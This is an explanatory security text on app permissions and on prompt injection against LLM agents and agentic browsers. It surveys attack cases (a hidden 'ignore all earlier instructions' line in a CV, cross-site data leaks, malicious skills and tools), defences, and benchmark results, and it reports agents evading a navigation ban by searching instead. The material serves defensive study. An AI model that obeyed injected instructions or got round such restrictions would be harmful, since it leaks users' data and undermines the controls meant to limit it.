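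On a desktop, other programs can change a browser's permissions. *User Profiles* (2025) reports that browsers keep these permissions in files in the user's profile folder and accept any changes to them without checking them. The torch program could therefore edit such a file and give an attacker's website access to Ana's camera.

The most powerful way around permissions is an *accessibility service*, which some people with disabilities depend on to use their phones. It might read the screen aloud or tap buttons for them, so it needs to be able to read and operate other apps. A malicious one can read messages and one-time codes, open a banking app and make a transfer. It may also be able to tap "Allow" on Android's permission prompts, so granting it accessibility access could give it many other permissions.

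Cao and colleagues' study app shows how much information an accessibility service can collect. Participants had to turn on the app's accessibility service, and the app then recorded their answers to permission prompts, the text of other apps' explanations, and the buttons people tapped. The participants gave informed consent, but the developers of the other apps had no say.

Some people can't use their phones without accessibility services, so Android keeps these services but makes them harder to misuse. Users have to turn them on in the settings. Since Android 13, if an app came from outside a store, users normally have to lift another restriction first. Scammers can still talk people through these steps. Since Android 14, developers can also hide sensitive parts of their apps from services whose makers haven't declared them as accessibility tools.

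### Asking the user or deciding for them

The main argument for asking users is that they want different things. Participants in the United States refused 12% of requests and those in Hong Kong refused 33%, though the Hong Kong group had only 73 people. A platform that made the same decision for everyone would get it wrong for many users. People were also twice as likely to refuse a request they didn't expect, which suggests they use information about the situation that the platform doesn't have.

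Platforms also have their own interests. In the 2015 study, Google's location reporting service made about 31,700 permission requests per person each day while invisible to the user, more than any other app except Facebook. Most such requests may be harmless, but Google would have to judge its own service. Phone makers already give privileged permissions to pre-installed apps without asking the user.

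Many users don't understand permission prompts or can't remember how they answered them. They also have little bargaining power if an app won't work without a permission, whereas a platform can protect all of them with one rule. Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that the operating system shouldn't pass difficult problems on to users, and that Android should block some behaviour even if a few experts would find it useful.

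Most permissions probably don't need a prompt. Wijesekera and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for Android to ask about only 16% of permissions while an app is running and grant most of the others automatically. A prompt makes the most sense when people would give different answers and can judge the consequences. Ana knows whether she wants a local forecast, but she can't judge whether an app should send commands to a device driver, so Android decides that itself.

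A user who shares her location with a weather app can't easily tell what the app's company will do with it once it has left the phone, and neither can Android. Rahman and colleagues suggest that developers choose a standard label for each request, stating its purpose and whether the data leaves the phone. The labels would be easier to compare than explanations in the developers' own words. But the phone can't check whether a company does what its label says, so someone would still have to investigate and punish companies that lie.

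## Prompt injection compared with older injection attacks

An agent that screens job applications works with text from several people. Its developer wrote general instructions, a recruiter types a request, and a tool fetches the CVs. One applicant might add a sentence to his CV, in white text on a white background, telling the reader to ignore all earlier instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter can't see the sentence, but the tool extracts it with the rest of the text.

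### One sequence of tokens

The agent's software keeps a list of messages and gives each one a role:

| Role | Who wrote the text | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The developer | General instructions for comparing candidates |
| User | The recruiter | A request to score the CVs for an accounting job |
| Assistant | The model | A request to open a CV |
| Tool | Whoever wrote what the tool returns | The CV, including the hidden sentence |

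*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software joins the list of messages into a single string each time it calls the model. It then splits the string into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words represented by numbers. Labels show where each message starts and what role it has, but they are part of the same sequence. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it has written either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the list and calls the model again.

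If the model follows the hidden sentence, it approves the applicant. This is an *indirect* prompt injection because the applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote a CV that the system later processes. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system themselves. The harm in the CV example is one undeserved interview, but if the agent could also send email, a sentence in a CV might make it send the other applicants' details to a stranger.

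### The NCSC's argument

David C of the NCSC uses the CV example to warn developers against treating prompt injection as a new kind of SQL injection. He has noticed that people with web security experience often do this, and so expect a similar fix. A database engine carries out instructions and stores values or uses them in queries, and parameterised queries enforce this distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token.

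David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection completely, and suggests seeing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, as Hardy's compiler could have been with capabilities, but he thinks a language model can't. Developers should assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use all of its tools, and should limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is still too high, they shouldn't use a language model for the job.

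He also repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more rights than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger shouldn't be able to use. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues had proposed much the same for Android apps that receive messages from apps with fewer permissions.

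The fact that language models only predict next tokens doesn't by itself show that prompt injection can't be prevented. Computer memory doesn't distinguish instructions from data either, but a no-execute bit makes the processor do so, and someone might find an equivalent for language models. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible, but only for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them.

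A harder problem is that natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). A model has to interpret a CV to score it, unlike a database, which can compare a password without interpreting it.

### Marking and training a separation

Developers can put special markers, called *delimiters*, around outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this as useful but not a hard security boundary. One reason may be that models don't rely much on labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who wrote text from how it sounds, so they can mistake a command on a web page for one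 from the user.

Other methods train the model to respect the separation. *ResumeShield* (2026) describes *structured queries*, in which the developer reserves certain tokens as delimiters and trains the model to follow instructions only from the prompt part of the input. An *instruction hierarchy* ranks instructions by role instead, with the system first, then the developer, the user and tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one.

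Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested several defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life. They combined these with attackers' goals to make 560 test cases. The table compares delimiters, in a version called Spotlighting, with Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside data:

| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
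|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o, delimiters | 27.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, no defence | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, delimiters | 3.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, delimiters | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 9.0% | 53.4% |

Delimiters stopped about two thirds of the attacks that otherwise succeeded against Claude, but none of those against Llama. Training probably helped Llama more than the table shows, because the untrained model rarely finished the user's tasks and so may also have failed at some of the attacker's. The researchers chose older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack used in this test.

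In March 2026, OpenAI published *IH-Challenge*, in which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tried them on GPT-5-Mini during training and improved the ones that failed. A short program checked each of GPT-5-Mini's answers, for example to confirm that it didn't reveal a PIN it was supposed to keep secret. The model resisted 44% of the attacks in a fixed internal set of prompt injections before training and all of them afterwards. On a public test, its score rose from 88% to 91%.

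The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, the attackers succeeded on 7.1%. The tasks were like those used in training, such as keeping a PIN secret, so the figures don't measure how often a hidden sentence in an email would work.

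Defences of this kind generally do much worse when attackers adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study of twelve published defences, most of which had originally let almost no attacks through. Attackers who knew how the defences worked got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred.

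These results support David C's advice, but they also show that models can learn to treat instructions and data differently. The difference they learn is probabilistic, like address randomisation, so it protects best against attackers who get only a few attempts.

### Instructions an agent should follow

A model that ignored every instruction in outside text would also be less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue, a report of a problem in a software project. The issue's page says that it depends on another issue, so the agent decides to summarise both. They argue that whether such a change is welcome depends on where the text came from and how much it changes the task.

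Every AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Some defences use a separate model to detect and block instructions in outside text. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with a filter called PIGuard and 0% with ProtectAI's filter. Parameterised queries don't interfere with legitimate tasks in this way, because a website never needs to run a customer's name as SQL.

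Christodorescu and colleagues therefore think the closer parallel is *dynamic code loading*, in which a running program fetches more code, such as a plug-in. Web pages do this constantly, and browsers allow it but limit the new code with the same-origin policy, content policies and Subresource Integrity.

Agents lack two things that browsers use to handle untrusted scripts. They have no reliable way to tell who wrote an instruction, whereas a browser knows the address each script came from. They also have no dependable sandbox in which to follow an instruction with fewer rights. A website's owner chooses which scripts to include, but an agent's user often gives a vague request and expects the agent to work out the rest from what it finds.

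*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that the rest of the system should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program, and check its actions.

### How CaMeL handles an email

CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the prompt injection defence most like a parameterised query. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides the work between two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. The *quarantined* model processes outside text and has no tools.

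Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Bob's address is in the user's latest email. The privileged model receives only this request and turns it into a short program, something like:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", message, EmailAddress)
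send_email(to=address, text="See you at the meeting tomorrow.")
```

CaMeL's *interpreter*, a conventional program without any AI, then runs it:

1. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the email came from and who may read it.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
3. It labels the address as untrusted as well, because the address came from an untrusted email.
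4. Before it sends the reminder, it applies a *policy*, a rule that allows or refuses the action based on the labels. The policy might allow addresses that the user already trusts and ask the user about any others.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker. The program has no step that forwards the mailbox, and the privileged model never receives the instruction, so it can't add one. Similarly, text entered as a password can't add an OR condition to a query the database has already parsed.

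The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL adds the labels because the two-model design alone wouldn't catch this.

The designers call these labels capabilities, but they are records attached to a piece of data, unlike the tickets that Hardy preferred.

CaMeL has done well on *AgentDojo*, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded, but it needed almost three times as many tokens.

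Researchers have also begun to analyse such programs mathematically. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL's two-model design and proves a *noninterference* theorem, which roughly means untrusted data can't affect results labelled as trusted.

CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it starts. It converts the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a standard verification tool to search every path. A company's security team, for example, could use it to reject any plan that disconnects a computer without approval. The privileged model then gets a description of the path that broke the rule and can write a new plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

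### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) also separates planning from outside text, but it chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.

This helps with tasks in which the next step depends on what an email says. Suppose a user asks the agent to look through the latest three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

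1. FIDES fetches the emails and stores their text in a variable.
2. A quarantined model says whether they contain a meeting request, and can only answer yes or no.
3. The planning model receives this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants in a second variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without receiving its contents.

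A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so the policy can allow the agent to continue. If the planning model asks for the full text of an email instead, FIDES marks the conversation as untrusted, and its policy blocks actions with serious consequences from then on. This is close to the rule that David C passed on. A separate policy allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

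Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and, from separate runs, the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
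| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack on both agents. FIDES lost fewer tasks than the ordinary agent in three of the four areas because it kept most outside text away from the planning model. Its weak travel result came partly from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised that result to 68%.

The researchers labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company wouldn't know in advance where the attacks would be.

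### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can be made reliably safe with current models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs, so that outside text can't trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it. They describe six ways to do this:

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
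|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Text in the results has no effect on the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each document and gives a restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers | Change the answer about its own document |
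| Dual LLM | One model plans and another processes outside text | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's text once it has turned it into a request | Change the request, but not how the model words its reply |

The recruiter's agent could use map-reduce, in which a model reads each CV separately and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as years of experience. Ordinary software then ranks the forms. The hidden sentence can still improve its author's score, but it can't make the agent reject the other candidates, because no model receives two CVs at once. The drawback is that the agent can compare candidates only on the fields in the form.

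### False data and unexpected steps

None of these designs prevents an attacker from supplying false information. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would send to the right person. A parameterised query will likewise store a false address. But a false address leaves other database records unchanged, while a malicious email can make the model misreport the honest emails it processes at the same time.

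False information can also affect which steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A planning model writes a program with a branch for each outcome it predicts. An attacker couldn't add new steps, but could send the agent down the wrong branch by misleading the model that interprets the screen. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test.

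Tasks whose steps can't be predicted are harder still. On AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to change its plan, CaMeL completed none. No attacks succeeded either, but that is little evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. The result may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. But CaMeL's good score on AgentDojo is probably due partly to the benchmark, since Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks as requiring a change of plan.

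Costa and colleagues define data-dependent tasks more broadly, to include any task where the planning model has to receive some of the results. By this definition, more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES is designed to block most of these because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

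These designs also depend on correct labels. They all normally trust what the user types, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious website gives that text the user's authority. Someone also has to write and update the policies.

Researchers have hardly tested these external checks against attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one type of attack, so a more capable attacker might do better.

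When a policy can't decide whether an action is safe, CaMeL can ask the user. The CaMeL paper warns that this could cause the same prompt fatigue as phone permission requests.

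## Origin rules for agents that browse the web

Browser makers have begun to build agents into their browsers. Google launched auto browse, an agent for Chrome, on 28 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans a family trip by having the agent compare prices on airline and hotel websites.

Suppose Ana asks such an agent to summarise a forum discussion while she is also logged in to her bank. One comment contains an injected instruction, and the agent follows it:

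1. The agent opens the bank's accounts page, and the browser attaches Ana's cookie.
2. It reads her balance, which stays in the conversation.
3. It goes back to the forum and posts the balance as a public reply, using her forum account.

The same-origin policy doesn't stop this, because no script on the forum reads the bank's page. Defences against request forgery don't help either, because the agent fills in the forum's own form and the request therefore has a valid token and the right Origin header. Each site receives a request that looks as if Ana made it.

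### How often agents leak data between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas (in its "agent mode") could all read a frame from another origin. The researchers got Atlas to copy text from one origin's frame into another origin's form. The other three had the access this attack needs but didn't follow the simple injected instruction the researchers tried. For these browsers, the separation between sites is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't read frames at all, even from the page's own site.

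*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such leaks happen. In each test, an agent handled private data on one simulated website, such as a bank, and then visited a second one that contained an injected instruction. Atlas wrote the private data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs, ranging from 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages to 29 of 30 on imitation Google Forms.

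Leaks can also happen without an attacker. When a page embedded another site in a frame and the user asked for a summary to be written in the page's text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the framed site's data into the box every time. It leaked nothing when it visited two harmless sites one after the other.

### Trail of Bits' trust zones

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a January 2026 analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, divides an agentic browser into four *trust zones*. The first is the chat, including the agent's local state. The second is the outside servers that usually run the model. The third is the websites Ana uses, which should be separate from one another. The fourth is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents.

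The company then defines four ways in which data can wrongly cross between zones:

| Violation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat | The agent reads a malicious PDF |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent reads Ana's bank page |
| REV_CTX_IN | Something in the chat changes Ana's data or logins in the browser | The agent logs her in to another account |
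| CTX_OUT | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent opens an address that contains her balance |

Ana's example combines the first, second and fourth. Trail of Bits carried out such attacks on several browsers. It didn't name them because their makers had declined coordinated disclosure.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks with older web attacks. An injected document made an agent give false answers, much as reflected cross-site scripting changes what a page displays. A malicious Instagram message made an agent leak contact names and parts of other messages when the user asked for a summary. This resembles stored cross-site scripting, because the attacker's text is stored on a site that the victim trusts. In another attack, the agent fetched data from a site where the user was logged in and sent it to the attacker. Trail of Bits calls this functionally identical to cross-site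 request forgery, because the browser attaches the user's cookies automatically.

That last comparison understates the danger, because an agent can read the bank's reply and pass it on. A page that forges a request can change something at the bank, but it can't read the reply.

Trail of Bits proposes an extended same-origin policy, in which the browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, only to the listed origin if there were one, and nowhere if there were two or more, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. This would protect Ana's balance, but it would also stop the agent from reading a recipe on one site and ordering the ingredients from another.

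### Chrome's origin sets

Google uses almost the same shopping task to explain why agents have to work across sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design that lets an agent use several origins but tries to limit it to those the task needs.

Chrome is meant to keep two *origin sets* for each session. The agent can read pages from *read-only* origins, and can also click and type on *read-writable* ones. If Ana asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. Her bank would be in neither set, so Chrome wouldn't give the model any of the bank's data. Chrome would also keep the model from seeing frames from unrelated origins, such as adverts.

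The main model, called the planner, proposes the origins. A separate *gating function*, which receives no untrusted web content, decides whether they are relevant to the task. If the planner later proposes visiting a new origin, that origin must pass another check first. Chrome also requires any web address the model writes to be a known public one, because a made-up address could contain private data.

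Once the planner has chosen an action, a second model called the *User Alignment Critic* compares it with Ana's request. The critic can veto the action, for example if the planner tries to send a message when she asked only for groceries. It receives a description of the action but not the untrusted page content, so a web page can't inject instructions into it directly. Google says CaMeL partly inspired this design. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that it has a simpler job.

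Chrome asks the user in three situations:

- Before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services.
- Before it signs in with a password saved in Google's password manager. The model never gets the password itself.
- Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another action with serious consequences.

The first check uses a fixed list. The third is less certain, because Chrome has to recognise that an action is serious, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". A classifier also scans every page for prompt injection and can block actions it traces to an attack.

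Some of these protections, including the address check and the list of sensitive sites, are ordinary software. But Chrome uses a version of the critic to decide whether a new origin is relevant, so the boundary still depends partly on a model's judgement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well that decision would withstand malicious input.

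The first version was also simpler than the full design. It tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. This may explain why Chrome's agent read frames from other origins in early 2026. In August, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, again described the limit on origins, but didn't mention whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set. He did announce that companies can apply their data-loss rules to agents, and that Chrome's history labels the pages an agent opened. Google has meanwhile continued the rollout, and by October it had reached paying users in India, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

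Hiding frames also misses much of the content that other companies add to a page. Advertising and chat scripts often write directly into the page instead of using a frame, and the browser treats what they write as the site's own. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) examined 1,270 real pages and found that the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the main site. An advert that a script inserts into the shop's page would therefore pass Chrome's origin check.

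Iqbal's own system, INTACT, records which script created each element and gives the model one element at a time, so text in an advert can't affect what the model decides about the "Buy" button. In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks.

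*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that malicious browser extensions could also manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge and several other browsers.

### ceLLMate and the GitLab comment

Origin sets don't distinguish between actions on the same site. If GitLab, a website for managing software projects, is read-writable, the agent can add a comment there or delete a whole project.

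A rule about clicks wouldn't solve this. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *ceLLMate* that a click at position (246, 1023) can do different things depending on the page and the screen size. When they also tried forbidding an agent to navigate directly to a certain site, the agent found the site with a search engine and clicked on the result.

The ceLLMate system applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to websites, because their meaning is clearer than that of clicks. For example, a POST request to GitLab's `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key that gives access to the account's code, whichever button caused it. Each website publishes an *agent sitemap*, which lists such requests and what they do. The site or another trusted party then writes policies that allow or forbid these actions.

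Christodorescu and colleagues use the task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" to show what least privilege would mean for an agent. The agent could open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but could access nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate on a very similar task, in which the agent has to comment on an issue that "we are working on it". The system handles it in four steps:

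1. A model receives only the user's request and identifies the website, GitLab.
2. The model receives GitLab's list of policies and selects the smallest set that the task needs, which here means reading issues and writing issues.
3. The user reviews the selection and approves it.
4. A browser extension checks every request against the approved policies while the agent works.

The model never reads the issue before it selects the policies, so an injected instruction can't influence the selection. The result is still broader than the ideal:

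| What the agent tries to do | Ideal policy | ceLLMate's selected policies |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Comment on issue 745 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Comment on a different issue | Blocked | Probably allowed |
| Put private information in the comment on issue 745 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add a login key | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete the project | Blocked | Blocked |

The fourth row is a problem even for the ideal policy, because the policy controls where the agent can write but not what it writes. ceLLMate doesn't track where the words in a comment came from.

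To test ceLLMate's enforcement, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken full control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts to carry out the attackers' goals from an existing benchmark, such as stealing access tokens and deleting projects. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This shows that its checks work against forbidden actions, but the test covered only one website and left out attacks that misuse permitted actions.

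The system's measured overhead is small. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it and 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries, an increase of 7.25%. With 300 entries, the increase was 15%. The extension used about 25 MB of memory.

Selecting the right policies is harder. Three leading models chose exactly the right set for 94–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. In one case, a user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist, but the model mistakenly selected permission to add it to the shopping cart. A limit on cart value also doesn't limit total spending, because an agent allowed to check out a cart worth less than $50 could check out two carts at $49 each. ceLLMate can therefore also limit how many times an action happens.

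Coverage is the larger obstacle, because someone has to write a sitemap for every website and update it when the site changes. The researchers wrote entries for 51 GitLab functions by hand. ceLLMate also doesn't yet check WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids sitemaps by having a model judge each button from the user's task and the button's place in the page's structure. The model isn't shown unrelated text elsewhere on the page, such as a malicious review. On test websites, Prismata reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from an already low 29.9% to 26.6%.

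### Browsing without the user's logins

An agent can't read Ana's bank balance if it isn't logged in as her. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that doesn't share the user's cookies, history or stored data. Atlas offers a version of this. Its agent mode used personal pages only after the researchers switched it to a "logged in" setting.

Logged-out browsing doesn't require a sitemap or a judgement about which sites are relevant. It suits tasks that use only public pages, such as comparing flight prices. An attacker could still give the agent false prices or leak anything Ana had typed into the chat.

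But the agent then can't read her email, use her shop account or comment on GitLab as her. Trail of Bits suggests asking her to log in again inside the agent's browser when a task needs it. This limits an attack to the accounts she has logged in to there, but each login takes time. Claude for Chrome instead lets its agent use her existing logins and blocks it from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

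### Websites that offer tools to agents

*WebMCP*, a draft web standard, would let a page offer tools directly to an agent. A shop could provide one called `add_to_basket`, which takes a product number and a quantity. The agent would no longer have to work out which button to click, and a policy could refer to the tool by name.

It is difficult for an agent to know who provided a tool. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an advertising script included in the shop's page has the same origin as the shop's own code. Under the draft, the script can register its own tools and remove or replace the shop's. A tool declared read-only can also send data elsewhere, and its description can contain a prompt injection. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google's guidance warns that tools can be used to manipulate agents.

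Lee and colleagues changed the browser so that a script needs an unforgeable credential, much like Hardy's capabilities, to remove or replace a tool. This reduced the success rate of those attacks from 100% to 0%. They also had a model without access to tools inspect the tools' descriptions and results. It blocked all 80 injections in descriptions and 78 of 80 in results. The other two succeeded because the agent chose a tool based on its name alone and called it before the inspection had finished.

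The credential shows that the same script still controls a tool, but not whether that script belongs to the shop or an advertiser. Any script can get a credential by registering its own tool, and the first script to claim a name keeps it. The shop can reduce the risk by including fewer outside scripts, but an agent can't tell from the origin alone whether the shop has done so.

### Tasks that carry data between sites

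Many useful tasks for a browser agent involve moving data between sites. Berschadski's examples include an agent that copies public profiles into a recruiter's database, and one that logs in to several suppliers' billing sites to collect invoices. Trail of Bits' extended policy would block the profile copying once both sites were in the chat, and logged-out browsing would rule out the invoice collection.

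Wang and colleagues propose asking the user instead. Their system, SOPGuard, labels data with the origin it came from and keeps the label when the agent summarises or combines it. The user has to approve before the agent writes the data to a different origin. SOPGuard stopped every leak in their main tests, and tasks took 2–6% longer.

SOPGuard uses a model to identify which earlier data the agent actually used. Labelling everything in the conversation with every origin the agent has visited would be safer, but it would cause many false alarms. If Ana had checked her email earlier, even an ordinary forum reply would trigger a warning. Two of the three models tested were highly accurate, but a mistake could remove a label that should have triggered a warning.

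Even accurate warnings would interrupt work like the recruiter's every time the agent copied a profile. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that such prompts cause fatigue and that people don't reliably notice or act on them. Ana could approve a pair of sites once for the whole task, but then the agent could also copy private data between them that she never meant to share. This matters much more when it copies from her inbox to a public forum than when it copies a public recipe to a shop.

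## Sandboxes and permissions for agents on computers and phones

Chrome's origin sets limit which websites an agent can use, but an agent that runs outside the browser can also open files and run commands. Suppose Ana asks one to fix a bug in her website's code. The agent normally runs under her account, so it can open her SSH keys, just as the torch program could. Even if the agent's maker is honest, the agent might follow an instruction hidden in a file, or use the keys because they seem to help with the job.

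### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied OpenClaw and similar agents. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant, first released in November 2025, that runs on the user's own computer and works with files, email, calendars and chat apps. It can also install third-party skills, some of which include programs. The researchers match the parts of such an agent to those of an operating system:

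| Part of the agent | Counterpart | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Chooses what to do, and can be tricked |
| Runtime (the ordinary software around the model) | Kernel | Carries out requests and should check them |
| Tools | System calls | Give access to files, the network and other resources |
| Skills | Programs | Add new abilities |
| Context (the text the model receives) | Memory | Holds temporary data |

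A kernel has to protect the computer even if someone tricks the user into running malware. The researchers argue that the runtime should likewise enforce its rules even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. The runtime would act as a reference monitor, checking every tool call.

In many current agents, a single program runs the tools, manages the agent's memory and checks access to files, all with the same rights. Some rules exist only as text in the model's instructions, and later text can override them.

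### Attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four popular agents, mostly with the recommended settings. The attacker either sent the agent messages or supplied a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | Main protections | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A sandbox, which is off by default | 16 of 16 |
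| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw in a container with file and network limits | 11 of 16 |
| Nanobot | A small core program and an optional sandbox, which the researchers turned on | 7 of 15 |
| IronClaw | Sandboxes for individual tools and a list of permitted web addresses | 7 of 12 |

The totals leave out attacks that didn't apply, usually because the agent lacked the feature they targeted.

The sandboxes helped where they covered the whole route to a resource. NemoClaw's sandbox stopped attackers from rewriting the agent's code, changing its configuration or collecting credentials from the home folder. But all four agents gave one user's secret to another user who asked for it, and all four sent messages to strangers at an attacker's request. The attack on users' secrets requires several people to share an agent, so it wouldn't affect Ana if only she could message hers.

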